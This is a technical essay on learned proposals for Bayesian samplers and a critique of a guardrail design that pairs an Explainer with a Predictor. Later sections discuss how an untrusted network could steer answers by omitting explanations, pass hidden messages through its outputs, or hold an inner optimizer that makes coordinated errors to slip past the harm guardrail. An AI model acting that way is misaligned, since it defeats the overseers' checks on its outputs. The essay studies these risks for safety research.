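A Markov chain can make a perfect local move without using every variable. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-Learning MCMC Proposals*, trained a network to redraw nine yes-or-no variables in a grid. Its inputs were the current values of 14 neighbours and the probability tables of all 23 variables. In such a grid, once the neighbours' values are known, the remaining variables add no information about the nine, so leaving them out doesn't make a single move any worse. However, information still needs many moves to cross the grid.

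The network had two hidden layers of 480 units, and Metropolis-Hastings corrected its proposals. Wang and colleagues trained it on randomly generated grids so that they could apply it to new models without retraining. On 180 grids of up to 500 variables, it beat redrawing one variable at a time in nearly every case. It was also more accurate for a given running time than exact sampling of the same nine variables, although the exact sampler did better for a given number of passes over the grid.

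The advantage shrank as more relations between variables became deterministic. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small block size and expect larger blocks to help, but they note that sampling large blocks exactly becomes nearly as hard as posterior inference. A developer who follows this advice will gradually relax the limit on block size.

Local pieces can also be combined into a complete sampler. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, rearrange a Bayesian network so that the observations come first and each unknown depends directly on only some of the variables before it. In the simplest version, a program estimates each dependency by counting cases in training samples. It then proposes new values for up to k unknowns, one after another, and applies the acceptance rule. With enough training samples, k = 1 gives the Gibbs sampler, and setting k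 to the number of unknowns gives exact draws from the posterior. No piece has to iterate, because visible code runs the steps in sequence.

In an experiment on a 120-variable network, proposals of up to 20 variables initially did worse than Gibbs sampling because the sampler rejected more of them. With more training, they converged faster. Stuhlmüller and colleagues also replaced the counts with logistic regression, a simpler predictor that generally can't represent the posterior exactly. Logistic regression did better with few training samples, but the counts eventually overtook it.

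The method needs large tables when an unknown depends on many variables. If each flipping rule in the easy problem depended on only three earlier bits, 20 tables with at most 16 rows each would be enough. In the hard problem, every bit of x can depend on all of y, so even the first table would need a million rows.

### Simple outputs

Developers could also require the network to sample all its unknowns independently. The divergence then can't fall below the sum of the unknowns' individual posterior entropies minus the entropy of the joint posterior. Suppose two 20-bit strings are equally likely and differ in every bit. Each bit is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the best independent proposal under Paige and Wood's loss samples every bit uniformly. Its divergence is 13.2 nats, and it takes 524,288 draws on average to produce one of the two strings.

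If only one string is correct, the floor is zero. Twenty independent bits can describe that string perfectly, but the network still has to compute each one. A simple output family can therefore be very inefficient without ruling out any internal computation.

### Easier training goals

Developers could reduce the network's reward for doing more of the inference instead of restricting its capacity. With a one-step target, the network has to learn only the locally optimal proposal. If the program checks only complete strings, this proposal needs 524,288 draws for either version of g. In the easy problem, though, the program could reveal and check the bits of y one at a time, which would make the locally optimal proposal right at every step.

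Another option is to stop rewarding a proposal once it is good enough. In the 20-bit problem, the loss could be

max(0, −log q(x | y) − 3.5)

which gives no further reward once the correct string has a probability of about 1 in 32. Applying this threshold to each query matters. A network that solves three quarters of its queries perfectly and guesses blindly on the rest also has an average loss of 3.5 nats.

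The threshold is harder to set for posteriors with many explanations, because the loss also includes the posterior's unknown entropy. The program could use sample efficiency instead, but a missed peak doesn't show up in the importance weights. Training on the result of the full outer loop would also weaken the reward.

These measures reduce training pressure but don't limit what the network can do. It may reach a probability of 1 in 32 by iterating through 15 bits, and it may use a procedure it learned on harder queries where it had not yet met the threshold.

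### Frozen and hand-written proposals

Freezing a network prevents the sampler from changing it, as in Karan and Du's sampler, which used unchanged language models. But a frozen network keeps any iteration it learned beforehand, and the outer loop has to compensate for all of the network's remaining errors.

A hand-written proposal contains no learned algorithm, though it may contain a search. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2018), in *Using probabilistic programs as proposals*, combine heuristics with small neural networks. Their example proposal for fitting a line to data with outliers uses RANSAC, which repeatedly fits a line to a few random points and keeps the one that agrees with the most data. The network then models the uncertainty around the result.

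When a proposal is a program that makes random choices internally, the probability of its output is a sum over all the ways it could have produced that output. Importance sampling and Metropolis-Hastings use this sum in their corrections, but it is usually intractable. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka estimate it by running the program one or more times with the output held fixed, and they prove that both samplers still converge to the right answer, even with a single run per estimate. The need to correct for proposal probabilities therefore doesn't rule out random search inside a proposal.

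People can read a search written in ordinary code, but Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka's system also lets programmers include black-box code whose internal choices the system doesn't record, so whether a hand-written proposal can be inspected depends on the code its programmers include.

### The loop as memory

Several of these limits apply to one call of the network, but a sampler makes many calls. If the loop gives the network its previous output, that output acts as memory, and T calls to a network with L layers can carry out a calculation T × L layers deep. In the easy problem, a network that can take only one step per call can find the string in 20 calls. Memory can also make up for a partial view of y if the network sees different bits in different calls.

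The correction affects how far this can go. Under the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule, one-bit moves need more than 26,000 steps for a 50% chance of success, even when the proposal contains the answer. Importance sampling has no such restriction. The network can use all the previous draws to choose each new proposal, and that round's weights remain valid as long as the proposal gives some probability to everything the posterior allows. The network and the loop can therefore run a learned algorithm together.

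Carter, Elvira and Whitammer (2026) built such a sampler in *Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling*. Its proposal is a mixture of normal distributions, and a small network adjusts their means and variances over 15 rounds. In each round, the program draws samples, computes their weights and gives the results to the network, together with gradients of the target's log density. The network receives no separate description of the query, so its information about the target has to come from these evaluations.

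One test was a "funnel" in which the first of 50 unknowns determines the spread of the others. The learned sampler, whose network had about 124,000 parameters, estimated the log of the normalizing constant with an average error of 0.29 nats. Three samplers with standard hand-written update rules had errors of 18.6 to 23.0 nats with about the same number of evaluations. On a mixture of five normal distributions in five dimensions, however, a hand-written rule based on gradients did slightly better than the learned one.

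Much of this computation is easy to follow. The network uses only the current round's information, so only the means and variances pass to the next round, along with a counter that records the round. In the 25-dimensional tests, the proposal had 25 components and therefore 1,250 means and variances. Each has a known meaning, so people can plot where the sampler draws its samples and how widely they spread. They can also check every sample and weight.

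The reasons for each adjustment are harder to identify because they depend on the network's weights. Carter and colleagues show that the best update rule weighs the possible targets by their probability given what the sampler has observed so far. The network would therefore benefit from inferring which kind of target it faces, but the log doesn't show that inference directly.

The means and variances could also carry hidden information. Small changes in the components' arrangement might barely affect the current proposal but guide the network's next step. Training through all the rounds could encourage this, because it credits early adjustments for improving later proposals. Carter and colleagues compared training objectives, though they did not look for hidden information. The table gives the average error in the log normalizing constant, in nats, for four 25-dimensional families of targets.

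| Training objective | Hierarchical model | Funnel | Curved "banana" | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round, with gradients through earlier rounds | 1.28 | 0.27 | 2.13 | 374 |
| Final round only, with gradients through earlier rounds | 2.73 | 0.44 | 1.54 | 604 |
| Every round, with no gradients between rounds | 1.40 | 0.29 | 2.43 | 311 |

Cutting the gradients between rounds removes the direct reward for sending messages. It raised the error by 7% to 14% on three families and lowered it by 17% on linear regression, where every version was very inaccurate. Cutting the gradients therefore limits the use of the loop as memory with a fairly small loss of accuracy, although some messages may remain.

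Shrinking the network increased the error. On the hierarchical model, hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 units gave errors of 1.06, 1.28, 1.65 and 3.32 nats. Carter and colleagues suggest larger networks and updates that use the whole history as possible extensions. Both might improve the samples but would also make the learned algorithm harder to follow.

### Costs on the easy and hard strings

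The table shows the average number of draws in the 20-bit problem if the network makes the best use of what each limit allows. Unless a limit prevents it, the network can work out the easy string in one pass and test 31 random candidates per pass for the hard one. The shallow networks have too few layers to compute the hard g.

| Limit on the proposal | Easy g | Hard g |
|---|---|---|
| No further limit | 1 | 32,768 |
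| Five steps in sequence, one candidate | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
| Five stages, 16 candidates side by side | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Few parameters, but layers can repeat | 1 | 32,768 |
| Sees 10 of the 20 bits of y | 1,024 | About 33,000 |
| Independent output bits | 1 | 32,768 |
| One-step target, only complete strings checked | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| No reward beyond a probability of 1 in 32 | 32 | 32,768 |
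| Hand-written blind guessing | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| One-bit moves with the acceptance rule | Over 26,000 steps for an even chance | Over 26,000 steps for an even chance |
| One step per call, but the loop returns the last output | 20 | 524,288 |

In the last row, the network can use the hard string as a counter and try each candidate in turn. This avoids repeats but only halves the search.

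The proofs for the partial view and the one-bit moves hold for any network. They limit how much of the inference the proposal can do, but they don't show that it never iterates. A depth limit rules out long sequences of steps within one call, though the figure of 32,768 draws also assumes that the network is narrow and that the rules have no shortcut. Restricting parameters or training goals only makes internal iteration less likely or less rewarding. A proposal with independent outputs can't match a posterior whose unknowns depend on each other, but this doesn't limit how much the proposal computes.

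Developers have an incentive to relax all of these limits, and it is strongest where the limits prevent the most useful computation. In the easy problem, letting the shallow network take 15 more steps reduces the number of draws from 32,768 to one. Developers can get such savings without openly abandoning a limit if they add a few layers, widen the network's receptive field, enlarge the blocks it changes or store more information from previous rounds. They have much less reason to do this in speculative decoding because a rejected draft wastes so little computation, but few posterior samplers have a check that good at every step.

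## How far an untrusted proposal can change the answer

If a proposal iterates internally and developers fail to limit it, this may not matter as long as the outer loop's correction is exact. Importance sampling converges to the posterior for any proposal that puts some probability everywhere the posterior does. Given enough draws, even a network designed to mislead could only waste computation.

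The guarantee requires correct weights, so the program needs the true probability that the network proposes each candidate. If the network draws its own candidates with probability q(x) but reports r(x), the samples converge to a distribution proportional to p(x | y) · q(x) / r(x), and more draws don't correct the error. The outer loop can prevent this by sampling each next piece of a candidate itself, using the network's probabilities. Even then, the guarantee doesn't specify how many draws are enough.

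### A confident wrong answer

Suppose someone asks whether an action will cause harm. Explanations in which it is harmless have a total posterior probability of 70%, and those in which it is harmful have 30%. Within each group the network proposes explanations in the right proportions, but it picks the harmful group only once in a million draws. This still satisfies the condition for convergence.

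With 1,000 draws, 99.9% of runs contain no harmful explanation, so the estimated probability of harm is zero. Every weight equals 0.7 · p(y), and the usual diagnostics look perfect. The effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

measures how many equally weighted draws the sample is worth. Here it is 1,000 out of 1,000. An independence sampler that started in the harmless group would accept every candidate.

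A harmful explanation comes up in about one run in a thousand. Its weight is 300,000 · p(y), so the estimated probability of harm jumps to 99.8% and the effective sample size falls to about 1. The effective sample size therefore gives a warning only in runs that have found the missing group. Getting an estimate reliably close to 30% requires around a hundred visits to the harmful group, or about 100 million draws.

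An untrusted proposal can thus change the answer by leaving explanations out. If it practically never proposes any explanation from a set with total posterior probability m, the program samples from the posterior restricted to the other explanations. Each probability the program reports is then within m of the true value, apart from ordinary sampling noise. Its estimate of p(y) is typically 1 − m times the true value. Comparing the two would reveal the omission, but the true value is unknown.

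This can happen even if the network has no hidden aim, because the reverse KL divergence favours proposals that cover a single peak. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in training a network to generate theories, and compare it to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. A searcher can guess from the terrain where other mountains might be, but would have to visit every spot to be sure of finding them all.

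### Partial remedies

Hesterberg proposed in 1995 to mix the main proposal with a broad, fixed one. The program draws from

(1 − λ) · q(x) + λ · q₀(x)

where q₀ might be the prior, and uses this mixture in the weights. Whatever the network does, 1 + χ² is then at most 1/λ times its value for q₀ alone. Suppose λ is 10% and q₀ picks the harmful group once in a hundred draws. The mixture picks it about once in a thousand, so 10,000 draws contain about ten visits and usually put the probability of harm between 15% and 42%.

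The protection is only as good as the broad proposal. In the 20-bit problem with 10% blind guesses mixed in, finding the true string takes about 10 million draws on average if the network is useless. On queries where the prior would never find the answer in practice, the program still depends on the network. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest giving the system every scientific theory that people have already proposed and having it evaluate them all. This ensures that it doesn't overlook a known theory, though it may still miss better ones that nobody has thought of.

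Another remedy is to combine several networks. If the program draws from each of k networks equally often and uses their average probability in the weights, each explanation gets at least 1/k of the highest probability that any network assigns to it. One good network is therefore enough to find the harmful group. If each network misses the group on 10% of queries and their failures are independent, three networks all miss it on one query in a thousand. But networks with the same training data and objective probably miss it on many of the same queries. If all such networks fail on the same 5% of queries, adding more of them can't bring the failure rate below 5%.

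Comparing separate estimates of p(y) also helps to reveal omissions. Each estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding ten times the true value. However, it can be far too low in nearly every run. If one network's draws give 0.7 and another's give 1.0, the lower estimate is therefore more suspect.

*Bidirectional Monte Carlo*, which Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams introduced in 2015, tests a sampler on simulated data. The program simulates a pair x* and y as in Paige and Wood's training, so x* is an exact posterior draw for that y. Its simplest form with importance sampling compares two estimates:

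- the average weight of N ordinary draws, whose logarithm is on average too low;
- the same average with x* in place of one of the draws, whose logarithm is on average too high.

The true log p(y) lies between the two averages. If a proposal ignored the harmful group on every simulated query, as it does in the example, x* would fall in that group 30% of the time. When it did, the average weight would rise from 0.7 times p(y) to about 300 times p(y), a gap of 6 nats. The chance that none of twenty simulated queries shows the gap is less than one in a thousand, so a few tests can expose an error that would otherwise take millions of draws to find.

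These tests measure average performance on simulated queries. If 300 simulated queries reveal no omission, the average missed probability is below 1% with 95% confidence. That doesn't rule out a network that fails on one query in a million, which might be the query that matters. Real observations may also differ from anything the model generates. Grosse, Ancha and Roy addressed this in 2016 with a protocol for checking whether simulated data are relevant to a real data set. But they designed it for ordinary samplers, and a network that can distinguish simulated queries from real ones could perform well only on the simulated ones.

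### The Explainer and the Predictor

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, plans to use an untrusted proposal with a separate evaluator. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the proposal is the Explainer, a learned generative model. Given a query, it suggests a small set of relevant statements whose truth is unknown, and it can also arrange them in a chain or graph. For example, if the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer could propose the steps of a proof sketch. A program samples truth values for the statements from the Predictor, a network that assigns probabilities to statements. It then uses the Predictor to compute the probability of the answer given each sample, and averages the results. The paper describes the Explainer as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth".

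The Explainer also influences what the Predictor learns. The training data record most texts as claims, so "the Earth is flat" becomes "this source stated that the Earth is flat". For every such claim, the Explainer must also propose the statement that the claim is true. The Predictor then has to estimate both the probability that the claim is true and the probability that someone would make it.

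Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe the same division between a generator and an estimator. They argue that only the estimator must be neutral. The generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided the estimator can evaluate them neutrally and the generator can act only with its approval. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted prover.

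This arrangement differs from importance sampling, because the Explainer chooses which statements to consider, not whether they are true. If the Predictor's probabilities are consistent, then for any statement z

Q(answer) = Q(z) · Q(answer | z) + Q(not z) · Q(answer | not z)

so the exact average doesn't depend on which z the Explainer picks. This remains true if it chooses each new statement after seeing the sampled truth values of the previous ones. An irrelevant statement then only wastes computation.

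A real Predictor's probabilities are not fully consistent, so the Explainer has some influence over the answer through the statements it proposes. Suppose the Predictor gives statement z a 50% probability of being true, and puts the probability of harm at 10% if z is true and 2% if it is false. Averaging over z gives a 6% probability of harm. For another statement, the Predictor gives a 90% probability of being true, with a 1% probability of harm if it is true and 5% if it is false, which averages to 1.4%. If the system blocks actions above 5%, it will block the action when the Explainer proposes the first statement but allow it when the Explainer proposes the second. Even with consistent probabilities, a small sample can mislead. If harm is almost certain when z is true but z has a probability of only 1%, ten sampled truth values will all be "false" about 90% of the time.

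The more consistent the Predictor's probabilities are, the less the Explainer can change the answer. *Safety from Honesty* describes training intended to penalize inconsistencies, so that an argument whose steps don't support its conclusion raises the loss.

### An evaluator that is also a network

In the 20-bit problem, a few lines of code compute g and compare the result with y. The verifier in a proof system is also a fixed procedure, with a mathematical guarantee against false proofs. The Predictor has no such guarantee, because it is a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior that the paper describes as generally intractable. A program can check a few statements exactly, by verifying a proof or running a piece of code. But no simple program can compute the correct probability that a drug is safe or that an action will cause harm.

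The argument about proposals also applies to the Predictor, since its training aims at the posterior too. Even when the untrusted generation is moved into the Explainer, the network that does the evaluation still performs this part of the inference. Averaging over the Explainer's statements can make the Predictor's task easier by splitting a hard question into simpler ones, but training still rewards the Predictor for answering each one as well as possible.

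Errors in the evaluation are also more persistent than omissions by the proposal. Suppose the proposal in the earlier example covers both groups, but the evaluator scores the harmful explanations a thousand times too low. As the program takes more draws, the estimated probability of harm converges to 0.04% instead of 30%.

Bengio and colleagues describe one systematic error of this kind. A network may have to estimate a theory's likelihood, which measures how well the theory predicts the data, because calculating it exactly would take too much computation. Some detailed theories assign high probability to only a few outcomes, and a network with limited computation may not find those outcomes, so it underestimates the theory's likelihood. They see this as partly useful, since it favours the approximations of chemistry over quantum equations that nobody can solve for large molecules. But it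 also biases the evaluator towards theories whose consequences are easy to compute, and generating more theories would not remove that bias.

Such errors matter most in the guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with withholding the answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds it. The Predictor's estimates therefore help determine whether its own answers are released. The defence is that even an imperfect Predictor is unlikely to make the particular errors that would cause the guardrail to release a harmful plan.

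### Training without feedback from consequences

LawZero's main reply is that training gives the Predictor no incentive to influence the world. The Predictor learns from a fixed data set, and the loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the network must not depend on what happens after deployment. The Predictor still learns to forecast the consequences of actions, including those of its own published answers, but training never rewards it for causing them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio likewise distinguished this training from reinforcement learning.

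*Safety from Honesty* expresses the idea as a symmetry under relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is *consequence-invariant* if any such relabelling affects it only by relabelling the resulting Predictors in the same way. The paper proves that the exact posterior has the corresponding symmetry.

In one of its examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction influences the direction. Swapping up and down preserves the prior. An invariant Predictor that pulled the number towards +10 on one side would have to pull it equally towards −10 on the other, so it couldn't steer the number to +10 from every starting point. It could still steer it to 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. The protection therefore requires a symmetry that moves the harmful outcome.

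The paper calls invariance a strong requirement that is difficult to test from a network's behaviour. How the formal symmetry relates to the practical rule against feedback is still an open question. Feedback can also occur more slowly, because later training runs may include observations of what earlier Predictors caused, but according to the paper, the current run cannot reward attempts to influence that future data.

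This reply concerns the purpose of the network's computation, not the amount. Accuracy alone rewards a Predictor for refining or comparing explanations internally. If the training satisfies the requirement, nothing directly rewards using that computation to steer events. The remaining concern is that a network could acquire an aim as a by-product of learning to predict well.

### The claim that coordinated errors are rare

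To address this concern, the paper divides Predictors into bands with nearly the same loss. It calls a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, deploying it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

where R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialized networks, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a million, the probability would be at most 0.1%. The proof only averages over the bands, so the result depends entirely on whether R and C are small enough.

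The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to miss 100 critical messages for each user. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a probability of 1%, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. According to the paper, this calculation is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

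But that number is tiny almost entirely because it assumes independence. Neural networks reuse the same features across many inputs, so one fault could make the guardrail underestimate harm in every conversation. If one network in a million had such a fault, R would be at least one in a million, no matter how many messages the harm required.

An appendix makes the assumptions more explicit. It bounds the dangerous fraction in a band after training by

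exp( K + K₀ + log N − d · Ψ )

Here d is roughly the number of possible queries, Ψ measures how quickly dangerous errors become rare as d grows, and N counts the patterns of error that could produce the harm. K₀ corrects for any bias in the initialization, and K measures how well the features that influence training, such as gradients, happen to single out dangerous Predictors. The bound is tiny if d · Ψ is much larger than the other terms. According to the appendix, Ψ can become very small if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly change the loss. A common fault that affects only a few training queries could lie in such a direction.

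C is also difficult to estimate because trained networks are so unlike random ones. For instance, Saparov and colleagues found a path-finding algorithm in trained transformers that was absent from networks with random weights. Training can make a particular internal algorithm far more common because it improves prediction. If such an algorithm sometimes comes with a tendency to make coordinated errors, C could be very large even without feedback from consequences.

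The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. It suggests training many networks, searching for dangerous ones within narrow ranges of loss, and testing whether gradients or other quantities available during training predict which are dangerous. Finding many dangerous networks would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

Readers who doubt the theorem can use a simpler argument. As training continues, the Predictor approaches the posterior, which is safe with an adequate guardrail. This argument avoids assumptions about R and C but requires the Predictor to get close to the posterior, which may be impossible on hard queries.

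The rarity argument also depends on starting from random weights. LawZero plans to do this in the long term because language models learn from text written by people with goals. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting existing language models as guardrails, and we can infer little about those models from the fraction of dangerous networks at random initialization.

### No computation to spare

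In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that an inference network could always use more computation, so diverting some to a secret plan would make its predictions less accurate elsewhere. They also argued that the prior penalizes theories containing hidden agents, because each additional bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. Ten bits of instructions for an agent would divide that probability by 1,024.

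The penalty on description length applies to the theories the system considers, not to the network's weights, so a network could assign a low probability to every theory about hidden agents while its own weights implemented one. Only the computation argument applies directly to the network.

That argument requires the hidden computation to raise the divergence enough for training to remove it. Suppose the divergence is 4 nats and, as in the earlier model, is inversely proportional to the fourth root of computation. Diverting 0.1% of the computation then raises it by only 0.001 nats. Gradient descent might still remove the hidden computation over a long training run, but the pressure to do so would be weak. A plan could also be inactive on most queries, with the network checking only for a few signs that the current query matters to the plan. A network large enough for hard queries also has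 spare computation on easy ones.

Limited computation also doesn't discourage useful iteration. If a general search procedure helps a network answer many kinds of queries, scarcity is a reason to learn one procedure and reuse it. The scarcity argument therefore bears on whether the network would maintain a hidden goal, but it doesn't weaken the case for internal inference. Bengio and colleagues say that more research is needed to understand the threat.

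Bengio and colleagues also want the system to keep no memory between queries, which would prevent any plan that needs to track its progress from one query to the next. But the same weights answer every query, so a fixed rule for underestimating certain harms would produce coordinated errors without any memory. The guardrail may also receive a history of past queries as context, which would restore some of the information the restriction is meant to remove. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the query itself. They suggest leaving out references to the AI or asking about a hypothetical world in which its answers have no effect.

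### An optimizer hidden in the weights

*Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that its design does not fully solve the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a model to report what it internally represents as true. The Explainer can only propose statements in words, and the Predictor may have internal representations that no statement expresses. The concern that remains, according to the paper, is an "inner optimizer in Q's weights" that gives generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. (Q is the Predictor.)

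The paper replies that such an optimizer would either show up in the explanations, where people could find it, or have to keep making coordinated errors, which would raise the loss and be rare. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly expect that requiring explicit causal reasoning will make preferences harder to hide.

The errors' effect on the average loss depends on how often they occur in training. If the correct probability of harm is 30% and the Predictor gives 0.03%, the excess loss on that query is 1.8 nats. If a tenth of the training queries concern safety and the error affects one in a thousand of those, the average loss rises by less than 0.0002 nats. The paper requires training to give safety queries substantial weight, which helps against errors that affect many of them but is much less effective against errors on a narrow class of queries, particularly one that rarely comes up in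 training.

Critics of the plan object that selecting networks for accuracy might itself produce an agent, even if nobody rewards it for consequences, because an agent's reasoning could be a good way to make predictions. They also argue that the problem of latent knowledge remains as hard as before, since someone still has to ensure that the network's answer to "is this true?" reflects what it has worked out internally. Finally, they object that the explanations give the system a way to influence people beyond the probabilities it reports, since a misleading argument could persuade its reader even if the Predictor assigns its conclusion a low probability.

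Some critics contrast a single trained network with methods that keep many explicit hypotheses and act only when all the plausible ones agree. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, its disagreement can prevent a harmful action. Deep learning provides no comparable guarantee, because one network replaces the whole collection and its error on a new query has no known limit. Enumerating the hypotheses would restore the guarantee but is intractable for most queries.
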